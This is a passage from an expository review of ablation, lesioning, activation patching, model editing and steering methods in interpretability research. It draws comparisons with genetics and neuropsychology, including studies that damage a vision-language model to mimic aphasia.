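Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared replacement values, and most found smaller differences than Li and Janson's figures suggest. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing them cut performance on these problems by about 41% with zeros and 36% with means, compared with about 6% for five random heads. In *Through the Looking Glass*, results with zero, mean and resampled values differed by at most seven percentage points when the selected components were removed, but by thirty when everything else was replaced. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranked highest for recalling facts under both zero and mean ablation, although the effect sizes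 differed.

These results don't necessarily contradict Li and Janson. The median component in GPT-2 small probably contributes little to naming John, so side effects can easily make up most of its measured importance. The newer studies mostly compared replacements on components already selected as important, where the loss of information should be large.

Agreement between zero and mean ablation is also less reassuring when a model's mean activations are close to zero, because the two methods then make nearly the same change. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from the two methods across tests of grammar. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five model families, including Llama and Mistral, where the mean activations are very close to zero. It was only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means are often well away from zero. The study also shows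 why an ablation needs a control. Mean ablation of the units selected for grammar reduced performance by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for random units.

*Thinking Sparks!* used only zero ablation because the practical versions of mean ablation often failed to separate one group of heads from another. It therefore treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal". This is a sensible way to report the result because readers can see which intervention the claim depends on.

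Another revision varies the amount of ablation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which splits a network's weights into smaller parts, counts a part as unimportant on a given input only if any amount of it can be removed without changing the output. The method therefore tests random partial removals as well as complete ones. This is stricter than testing a single replacement value, which might happen to be harmless. Biologists do something similar when they reduce a gene's activity instead of abolishing it.

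### Selective units and the choice of readout

The measurement used after an ablation can affect the conclusion as much as the value that replaces the removed part. In 2018, differences in measurement led to a disagreement about whether neurons that respond to one kind of image are important.

Morcos and colleagues, then at DeepMind, studied networks that classify handwritten digits, small photographs and the larger photographs of the ImageNet collection. Their units were single neurons or, in networks that apply the same neuron across the whole image, all the copies of one neuron together. They scored each unit with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

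selectivity = (average on its favourite class − average on the others) / (sum of these two averages)

A unit that averages 8 on beds and 2 on everything else has a selectivity score of 0.6. The researchers zeroed each unit and measured the change in the network's overall loss. In the digit network, selectivity barely predicted the damage, with a correlation of 0.095. In the network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so deleting selective units tended to do less damage. This was mainly due to the early layers. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

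Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated this kind of experiment and measured accuracy separately for every class. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Deleting a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one class out of 365 lowers the overall average by about 0.06 points, so the average could hardly reveal this damage.

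They confirmed that selectivity predicts overall damage poorly, but found that it does predict how much deleting a unit hurts the worst-affected class. The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance, so their controls are important. Deleting random directions in the network's activations did less damage to individual classes than deleting units. They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's properties, which class deleting the unit would hurt most. On networks it had not seen, it picked the right class about 38% of the time.

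Both groups therefore measured correctly, and their results are compatible. Researchers who expect a component to have a specific function need a measurement specific enough to detect the loss of that function. Neither experiment shows whether a network has to develop selective units, because ablation tests only the trained network, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out.

A specific readout can mislead too, if it is the only one. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the components behind six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five language models. For each example they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP layers with the highest estimated importance, and they kept the components that recurred in at least half of the examples. They then zeroed this set and compared the result with zeroing a random set that had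 the same mix of heads and MLP layers:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / intact accuracy

If a model scored 80% intact, 60% with the random set removed and 20% with the chosen set removed, the necessity would be 0.5. The random set is a control, because removing that much of a model would do some harm whichever parts were removed.

The chosen sets were clearly necessary for most tasks, but deleting another task's set did nearly as much harm. On average, deleting a task's own set reduced performance by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more, depending on how Li and Subramani estimated importance. The sets overlapped heavily, mostly in their MLP layers. A researcher who tested only addition might have concluded that the components formed an addition circuit, when the model needs them for almost everything.

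Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks but far less consistent across examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of those selected for a typical example. These conclusions also held under mean ablation, so the use of zero ablation does not explain them.

### Removing a part at some layers and words only

Mice without the gene *Brca1* die as embryos, so an ordinary knockout cannot show what the gene does in adult breast tissue. Geneticists get around this with a conditional knockout. They place short DNA sequences on both sides of the gene and arrange for only the chosen tissue to make Cre, an enzyme that cuts out the DNA between those sequences. In some versions, Cre works only after the animal receives a drug, so the geneticist can also choose when to remove the gene.

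Researchers can limit an ablation to certain tokens and layers, much as biologists can limit a knockout to certain tissues and times. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, just as an animal has nearly the same genes in every tissue, but a component may matter at some tokens and not at others. Layers correspond to time because the computation passes through them in order.

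Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They say that genetic analysis partly inspired the approach. They prevented the final position from attending to chosen earlier words within a window of nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 XL and five in the larger GPT-J. To do this, they set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the model turned them into weights, which makes those weights zero.

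Blocking attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, and the critical layers were earlier. The models therefore seem to bring in the relation, "is owned by", before the subject. Deleting whole attention layers could not have separated these two steps.

Geva and colleagues also zeroed the output of either the MLP layers or the attention layers, ten layers at a time and only at the subject's last token. To measure the effect, they counted how many words related to the subject they could decode from its representation, such as "Marvel" and "Stark" for "Iron Man". The early MLP layers were the main source of this information.

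The attention knockout cuts only the direct route. Information about "Beats Music" may have moved to another word at an earlier layer, and the final position can still get it from there. The model may therefore have used the subject even if the block doesn't harm its prediction. Blocking a word also amplifies the information the head takes from the other words, because attention weights must add up to one. If a head gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three words and a researcher blocks the first, the other two weights rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

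*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) applied knockouts to newer models and found that, in those based on Qwen, the early attention layers contributed more to recalling facts at the subject's last token than the MLP layers did. Early MLP layers may therefore dominate only in certain families of models, much as the effect of losing EGFR depends on the strain of mouse.

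## Inferring function from patterns of impairment

A knockout shows that a system needs the missing part for a particular task. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thought and behaviour, try to learn more by comparing what a patient has lost with what the patient can still do. In the 1860s Paul Broca described patients who could hardly speak but seemed to understand speech. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described others who spoke fluently but understood little. Each group had lost an ability that the other had kept, so neurologists concluded that speaking and understanding depend on different parts of the brain. Researchers now reason similarly about language models, and a group at the University of South Carolina has compared a damaged model with people who have had strokes.

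### From a spared task to separate machinery

When damage impairs task A but spares task B, neuropsychologists call the pattern a single dissociation. A may rely on machinery that B does not use, or it may simply be harder. Suppose both tasks draw on one pool of capacity, and A needs 80 units of it while B needs 40. An injury that shrinks the pool from 100 units to 60 leaves too little for A but enough for B.

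A double dissociation adds another patient with the opposite pattern, who can do A but not B. A single pool cannot explain this, because an injury that leaves too little capacity for B also leaves too little for A. The full argument for separate machinery runs as follows:

1. Damage in one patient impairs A and spares B.
2. Damage in another patient impairs B and spares A.
3. Both brains had the same organisation before the damage.
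4. Each damaged brain works like the intact one with something missing, and has not reorganised itself.
5. Only separate machinery for A and B could produce opposite patterns of loss.
6. Therefore A and B use separate machinery.

Researchers can damage two copies of one model to guarantee that both started with the same organisation. The model also can't relearn anything while its weights are frozen, although other components may still compensate during a run. Neither is guaranteed in stroke patients, especially when clinicians test them months or years after the stroke. But even in a perfectly controlled experiment, inferring separate machinery from opposite losses depends on the claim that nothing else could produce them.

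### Reading networks with no separate modules

Doubts about that claim came partly from small networks that researchers trained to read and then damaged. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, may read "river" as "ocean", an error of meaning, and "scandal" as "sandals", a visual error. A patient who makes both kinds of error might seem to have two injuries, one to the machinery for word forms and another to the machinery for meanings.

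Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice tested this idea in *Lesioning an Attractor Network* (1991). They trained a network to convert the letters of a word into features of its meaning. A loop of "clean-up" units pulled any roughly correct pattern towards the nearest learned meaning. Hinton and Shallice then damaged one place at a time by removing units or connections, or by adding noise to the weights. Damage almost anywhere produced both kinds of error. Words with similar spellings initially put the network in similar states, so even damage to the clean-up loop can cause the network to settle on the meaning of a similarly spelled word. A patient who makes both kinds of error may therefore have only one injury.

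*Deep Dyslexia* (1993), by David Plaut and Shallice, extended the work to other network designs and added a stage that pronounced the words. One network read both concrete and abstract words, and they gave the concrete words more features of meaning. Damage to the direct route from letters to meaning impaired the reading of abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up loop impaired the reading of concrete words more, a pattern called a double dissociation.

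In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), Plaut pointed out that this network had no module for either kind of word. Both kinds passed through the same units. The many features of a concrete word support one another, so the clean-up loop could help concrete words more, while abstract words relied more on the direct route. An example with invented numbers shows why this difference is enough to produce a double dissociation. Suppose task A gets 0.7 of its support from part X and 0.3 from part Y, task B gets the reverse, and a task succeeds if its total support is at least 0.5.

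| Damage | Support for A | Support for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | Both succeed |
| X destroyed | 0.3 | 0.7 | Only B succeeds |
| Y destroyed | 0.7 | 0.3 | Only A succeeds |

Tasks A and B both use parts X and Y, yet the results look as if X were the module for A and Y the module for B. Neuroscientists had a similar problem when they disabled single transistors in a simulated microprocessor.

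The double dissociation does seem to have found a division in the system, since X and Y are different. But this supports a weaker conclusion than the traditional argument draws, namely that the tasks depend on different parts to different degrees. A researcher needs other evidence to learn what each part does.

Plaut also compared lesions of the same size and location that differed only in which connections were randomly removed. Their effects varied enough to make him wary of theories based on single patients. The same caution applies when a researcher deletes one random set of components from a layer and describes the result as the effect of damage to that layer.

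### Language-selective units in language models

Damage to certain areas of the left hemisphere can impair language severely while leaving a person able to do arithmetic or play chess. The exact position of these areas differs from person to person, so neuroscientists find them with a localiser, a short scan in which the person reads sentences and lists of pronounceable non-words. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences make up that person's language network.

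AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave the same kind of material to a range of language models. For each unit they compared the activations on sentences with those on non-words:

selectivity = (mean on sentences − mean on non-words) / standard error of the difference

They silenced the small fraction of units with the highest scores, and the models then did much worse on language tests. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. The selected units also predicted recordings from the human language network better than random units did. The team tried similar localisers for reasoning and for thinking about other people's minds, and found specialised units in some models but not in others.

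The comparison with random units shows that the damage depended on which units the researchers silenced, but not that it was limited to language. To show that, they would need a different task that the model can still do after the damage. Such a task is hard to find for a text model, which must read the question before it can do any arithmetic or reasoning. Random units may also be a poor control if the silenced units had unusually large activations. Setting a few such activations to zero can ruin a model's performance even if they carry almost no information about the input, as the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B showed. Control units with average activations similar to those of the silenced units would help to exclude this explanation.

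### A damaged model in the aphasia clinic

The South Carolina group's comparison starts with patients who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Most people with aphasia have trouble naming pictures, but their mistakes vary. Shown a picture of a cat, one person may say "dog", another "mat", and another nothing. Neurologists have used such errors for over a century to infer which parts of the brain a stroke has damaged.

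Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, published in February, proposed to use this knowledge as an outside check on interpretability research. They damaged LLaVA-1.6, an open model that answers questions about images, and left its image encoder intact. In one of the 40 layers of its 13-billion-parameter language model, they changed a randomly chosen share of the weights:

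new weight = old weight × (1 + ε)

Here ε is random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ that the researchers choose. The noise can be large enough to reverse a connection's effect, which a stroke does not do to the connections between nerve cells. At σ = 1.5, about a quarter of the affected weights change sign, so that connections that excited a neuron now inhibit it.

The researchers had an archive of 410 people with long-standing aphasia, of whom 214 had usable data for picture naming and 184 for a sentence-completion test. They trained a simple regression for each of 24 brain regions to estimate, from a patient's errors, how much of that region the stroke had destroyed. The best regression explained about a quarter of the variation between patients for naming and about a fifth for sentence completion. The researchers fed the damaged model's error rates into the regressions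 to obtain an imaginary brain lesion. They then compared this lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's, and with the average lesions of random groups of five patients.

The similar patients gave a better match than random patients in 67.1% of the 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of the 2,228 sentence-completion conditions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The improvement was small. In naming, the correlation between the imaginary and real lesions rose by a mean of 0.013 and a median of 0.073.

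It is also unclear how much we can learn about the model from this result. The regressions were fitted to these same patients' errors and lesions, so if a researcher typed in made-up error rates that happened to resemble some patients' rates, the predicted lesion would tend to resemble those patients' lesions too. The result therefore mainly shows that the model's error rates often fall within the human range. In another finding, the regressions predicted damage to brain areas that handle meaning when the damaged model made mostly errors of meaning, and damage to areas that assemble speech sounds when it made mostly errors of sound. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that this division may come from the patient data.

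In July 2026, Yang, Guan and colleagues tested whether damaging the same model could reproduce the errors of individual patients (*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*). They sorted responses into seven categories and counted a category as matched if the model and the patient differed by no more than one person's results typically differ between two sittings of the test. For 97.8% of the 278 patients, some damaged version of the model matched at least six categories.

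But the researchers chose each patient's match from 200,000 runs, and a search that large can find a good match for almost anything. Their control experiment is more informative. When they drew only five damage settings at random for each patient, one of the five matched at least six categories for 34.9% of patients. Artificial settings that kept the range of each category but broke the relations between categories succeeded for 25.8%. The damaged model therefore captured something about which errors occur together, but much less than the headline figure suggests. When only five categories had to match, it did no better than the artificial settings.

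The type of damage also affected the result. In an earlier comparison on 81 patients, noise matched at least six categories for 80.7% of them, while two ways of zeroing weights did so for 56.2% and 54.2%. The researchers chose noise partly because it fitted best, so the good fit is partly a result of that choice.

### What the errors reveal about the damage

A neurologist tries to infer from a patient's errors where the injury is. In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (August 2026), Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues tested whether damage to the model can be inferred from its errors in the same way. They trained a second network to predict, from the damaged model's responses, which layer was damaged, what share of units was affected and how strong the noise was.

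The second network identified the right layer in 14.8% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance, and came within five layers in 77.6%, compared with 27.5% by chance. It estimated the share of damaged units better, explaining about 57% of the variation. The researchers then applied the estimated damage to a fresh copy of LLaVA and obtained a very similar set of errors in 81.4% of cases.

In a repeat of this check, the success rate was 79.9%. Replacing the estimated layer with a random one reduced it to 62.8%, and replacing the estimated amount of damage with the average amount reduced it to 42.4%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the errors depend more on how much of the model they disrupted than on where. If damage to different layers produces much the same errors, we can't use those errors to infer what each layer does.

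*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) reports that a companion analysis by Guan and colleagues found a difference between layers. Damage to a group of deep layers favoured errors of sound over errors of meaning. The opposite effect appeared only as a statistically non-significant trend, so the analysis found half of what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation.

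### Which pictures cause the errors

The November study by Yang and colleagues is the most ambitious of the series, because it tries to use the model to learn about people. Many psychologists think people name a picture in two stages, first choosing a word by its meaning and then assembling its sounds. LLaVA produces pieces of text and never assembles sounds. Yang and colleagues reasoned that if the two stages are separate in people, the damaged model should share patients' difficulties with choosing words but not with assembling sounds.

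They also used a stricter comparison, because a model could make as many errors of each type as a patient but make them on different pictures. For each of eight types of response, they ranked 175 pictures by how often each produced that response, once for 88 patients and once for the damaged model, and correlated the two rankings.

| Response | Example for a cat | Expected to align? | Correlation |
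|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | Yes | 0.50 |
| Semantic error | "dog" | Yes | 0.32 |
| Mixed error (meaning and sound) | "rat" | Yes | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word | "table" | Yes | 0.44 |
| Non-word close to the target | "cag" | Undecided | 0.35 |
| No response | silence | Undecided | 0.42 |
| Formal error (a real word that sounds similar) | "mat" | No | 0.11 |
| Neologism (a non-word unlike the target) | "flonk" | No | 0.08 |

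Six of the eight types aligned, but the two that the researchers had classed as phonological did not. The researchers take this as independent evidence that people choose a word and assemble its sounds in separate stages.

The evidence for a prediction is weaker than it sounds. Fridriksson and colleagues had noticed in February that the model made too few errors of sound, and the July study found that formal errors were the only kind it could not produce at human rates. The November paper acknowledges that its prediction came from this earlier anomaly. The new test could still have failed, because it concerned which pictures caused the errors, not how many there were, but the researchers already knew that the model did not produce formal errors as patients do.

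The close non-words are a bigger difficulty. The standard two-stage theory assigns them to the sound stage, so they should not align between patients and a model without that stage, but they did. Yang and colleagues suggest that complicated words fail at the sound stage in patients and at the meaning stage in the model, and that both find the same pictures hard. But shared difficulty could also explain why the other categories aligned, since a picture that is hard for both, such as a stethoscope or a microscope, gives more opportunities for almost every kind of mistake. Whenever patients' most common error on a picture was something other than silence, the model's most common error on that picture was different. On many hard pictures, patients produced a distorted version of the word while the model produced no valid answer. The explanation therefore shows how two systems can fail on the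 same pictures for different reasons, a possibility that Yang and colleagues must rule out for their argument to hold.

For the two categories that did not align, the correlations fell short of statistical significance but may still be real. The plausible range for formal errors, −0.04 to 0.26, overlaps with the range for semantic errors, 0.17 to 0.46. When the researchers damaged one layer at a time, the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27 at layer 19. This is the highest of 40 figures and so probably overstates the alignment, but it makes "no alignment" hard to defend. In July the group also said that the model's trouble with formal errors was "not an absence of phonemic structure", since damage often made it produce non-words that sounded like the target, but in November they wrote that such models lack phonological encoding entirely.

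Yang and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran, on the grounds that they had stated their predictions in advance. This hardly matters for the six aligned categories, whose results would easily remain significant after a correction for eight tests. It matters more for the four smaller models. For each one, they searched up to 3,200 damage settings and reported the best correlation with patients' correct answers, which ranged from 0.21 to 0.27. If there were no real relationship, correlations across 175 pictures would typically differ from zero by about 0.08, and the best of 3,000 independent tries would be around 0.26. The settings are not independent, so the best correlation expected by chance is probably somewhat lower. Even so, these results are weak support for the claim that the finding extends to other models.

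### How far the finding extends

The smaller models did not reproduce the pattern across error types either, with only one or two of the eight categories aligning in each. Size may not be the reason, because the researchers ran these models in different software, and the original 13-billion-parameter model also aligned on only one or two categories when they ran it in that software. The central result therefore depends on running one model in a particular way. The researchers leave the question of size to a companion analysis that compares models within the same software, but their paper concludes elsewhere that the experiments show a 13-billion-parameter model is necessary.

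Other groups have reached different conclusions about damaged language models. According to Yang and colleagues, Roll and colleagues (2026) damaged five text-only models and found that their symptoms were largely unlike human aphasia. They warned against treating a rough resemblance to a type of aphasia as a replication of it. Wang and colleagues (2025, 2026) worked with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Disabling some of these sub-networks produced speech that resembled Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. The studies used different models, kinds of damage and tests, so their results don't directly show which group is right.

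The July paper warns that similar outputs do not imply similar mechanisms. The damage setting that best matched a patient did not change reliably as the patient's naming improved, which is one sign that the mechanisms differ. This may be because recovery involves reorganisation in the brain, whereas each damaged model is a frozen copy with noise in one layer.

Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the work. Julius Fridriksson and Roger Newman-Norlund list the company ALLT.AI as an affiliation in all four papers. In February, Fridriksson and another co-author disclosed ownership interests in ALLT.AI and a related company, which hold patents on the approach. The July and November papers declare no competing interests. The commercial interest is a good reason to want a replication by a group with no stake in the method, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

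A more direct test would be to add what the model supposedly lacks. Yang and colleagues propose adding a component trained on speech sounds, which should lead the model to make formal errors on the same pictures as patients do. For the result to be convincing, researchers would also need to build a version with a component of the same size that isn't trained on sound, and run both versions through the same software.

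## Restoring and stimulating a part

Giving LLaVA a component for speech sounds would resemble what geneticists call a rescue, in which they put back what an organism lacks and check whether the lost trait returns. In 1982 Gerald Rubin and Allan Spradling worked with fruit flies whose faulty *rosy* gene gave them brownish eyes. They injected a working copy of the gene into embryos, and some of the descendants had normal red eyes. This confirmed that the faulty gene, not an unnoticed second mutation, had caused the brownish colour.

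A gain-of-function experiment activates a part of an otherwise normal organism and looks for behaviour that would not have occurred without the activation. Switching on *eyeless* in a fly's leg is one example. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) stimulated neurons in monkeys trained to report which way a field of dots was moving. They targeted MT, a region of the visual cortex where neighbouring neurons tend to prefer the same direction of motion. When they passed a weak current through a cluster of these neurons, the monkeys more often reported the cluster's preferred direction. The neurons' activity could therefore change a judgement as well as correlate with it.

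Biologists can also remove everything except the parts they think are enough. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with only 473 genes, made by stripping down the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*. It lives and divides, though only in a rich broth that supplies many of the molecules it can't make. The functions of about a third of its genes were unknown, so the researchers had found a minimal system without fully understanding how it worked.

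### Activation patching and the recovery score

Activation patching is the closest counterpart to a rescue. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the Dallas prompt and the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The researcher proceeds in three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, which mentions Dallas, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, which mentions Oakland, and record the readout.
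3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers continue.

A common readout is the difference between the raw scores that the model gives to two answers before it converts scores into probabilities. Suppose that the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento" is 4.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The recovery score is then

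recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 0.7

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The scores of different components need not add up to 1. If one head carries information about Dallas to the final word and a later layer depends on that head, patching either one may restore most of the answer.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can find. A component that represents the request for a capital has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it has little effect, even if the model depends on it heavily. To find that component, the researcher would have to change the request and keep the city.

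Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one is ablation with a resampled value. If the component has a working backup, this can give a different result from the rescue, which copies in the opposite direction.

### Tracing a fact, then editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a version of patching called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens. They then restored one internal state at a time and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

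Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Most of this seemed to come from the MLP layers, whose restored outputs recovered up to 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues also restored an early state while keeping the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring the earliest states then no longer had an effect, but restoring states in higher layers still had most of its effect. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in a representation of the subject and add memorised information about it.

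They tested this by changing the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a weight matrix W in an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations produced by the subject, and the value is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream in response. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds a new value v that makes the model answer "Paris". It then makes a small change to W so that

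new W × k = v

while disturbing other stored associations as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary training confined to one layer achieved 99.6%, so changing the answer did not by itself require knowing how the model stores facts.

The success of ROME does not by itself confirm the tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the two agree for individual facts by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and editing each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the highest recovery scores. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between recovery score and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained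 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

This is partly because nearly all the edits worked. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly linked to editing success when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, the task most similar to tracing. Even then, it was better to ignore the tracing results and edit an early or middle layer.

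Rubin and Spradling's flies suggest why this need not be a contradiction. The working copies of *rosy* entered the chromosomes at various places, often far from the gene's usual position, and still restored the eye colour. An inserted copy can therefore work at a site where *rosy* doesn't normally sit. Hase and colleagues propose something similar for facts: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They point out a difficulty with this idea. Later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, so it should matter where a fact enters. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, and editing shows where a researcher can override it. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence of where or how the model normally recalls the fact.

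### Swapping Texas for California

In steering, the researcher adds to an activation without necessarily copying it from another run:

new activation = old activation + α × v

Here v is a direction that represents some property and α is the dose. A simple way to obtain v is to average the model's activations on texts with the property and subtract the average on texts without it. Features from a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool also provide ready-made directions.

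Lindsey and colleagues used such features to check whether Claude 3.5 Haiku works out "Texas" as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin". They identified the features that represented California in a version of the prompt that mentions Oakland. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. These results are hard to explain if the model only has a stored link from Dallas to Austin. Replacing Texas with something that isn't an American state sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because later layers respond less readily to a kind of place that the question doesn't call for.

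The same paper reports that the model chooses some rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model planned for "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. Replacing the features for both words with features for "green" also changed the last word, but only when done at the line break.

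In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" and found that the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. The suppression experiment is better evidence of ordinary planning than this figure, because after suppression the model used another of its own candidate rhymes. A normal plan would produce a rhyme, but after injection the model often wrote lines that did not rhyme, such as "And all the world is wet and green" to follow a line ending in "fall". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the injected feature represented the animal as well as the word.

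Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the overall method succeeds on about a quarter of prompts, so the 70% is not its success rate. Even for poems, they found features for planned words only about half the time, and they chose the published cases from the successes. Some of the checks are also weaker than they look. The procedure holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer are guaranteed to agree with the graph. For this reason, they rely mainly on changes in the model's output.

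### Removing everything outside a circuit

Steering the model from Texas to California leaves the rest of it running, so it can't show how much of the model is needed to produce the answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took the minimal-genome approach. They trained small transformers in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform the task to a fixed standard, replacing every component outside the set with its mean activation.

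One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same type of mark that opened it, single or double. The surviving circuit was small enough to describe completely. An early MLP layer produces one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the current position, where the model predicts the matching mark. When the researchers also tried removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model in place, the model failed at the task, so the circuit was both sufficient and necessary under these conditions.

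The replaced components still contribute, much as the broth does for the minimal bacterium, because each supplies a constant and the circuit may need some of those constants to work. The search can also find a circuit that can do the task but is not the one the full model mainly uses. The removal test helps detect this, because removing such a circuit would have little effect on the full model's performance. It is not clear how far the results extend to ordinary models. Gao and colleagues trained their models to be sparse, which made them easier to take apart but somewhat less capable, and had only preliminary results on explaining models trained in the usual way.

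### Swapping the contents of a global workspace

Researchers have also used steering to test a theory from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain's many specialised processes mostly run separately and unconsciously. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude models have something with a similar function. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

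They looked for the workspace among representations that a model could put into words. For every token in the vocabulary and every layer, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later in the text. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get one direction per token. At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are active in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. They call this part of the activations the J-space, after the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that they average.

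Their main intervention swaps the amounts of two directions in an activation and leaves the rest unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

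Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's layers. If the "ant" direction already contained a little of "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. The difference indicates that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number.

The experiments on tasks that do not need the J-space are more informative about normal use. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages in Spanish and swapped the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read a question about them. The model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The "Spanish" direction was active in both cases, so the model had the information in its J-space when continuing the text but did not use it from there.

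The team also compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. They built a representation of each intermediate concept without using their directions, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder, although the remainder held most of the variation. When they held the relevant J-space contents at their normal values, the rate for the remainder dropped to 6%, so most of its influence had passed through the J-space.

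Removing the ten most active directions at each position also had a selective effect. The heaviest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step to nearly zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Together with the swaps, this is stronger evidence than steering alone would be. The researchers chose the directions for their effect on which words the model outputs, so it isn't surprising that changing them changes those words. But the effects on intermediate steps and the lack of effect on continuing a text did not follow from that choice.

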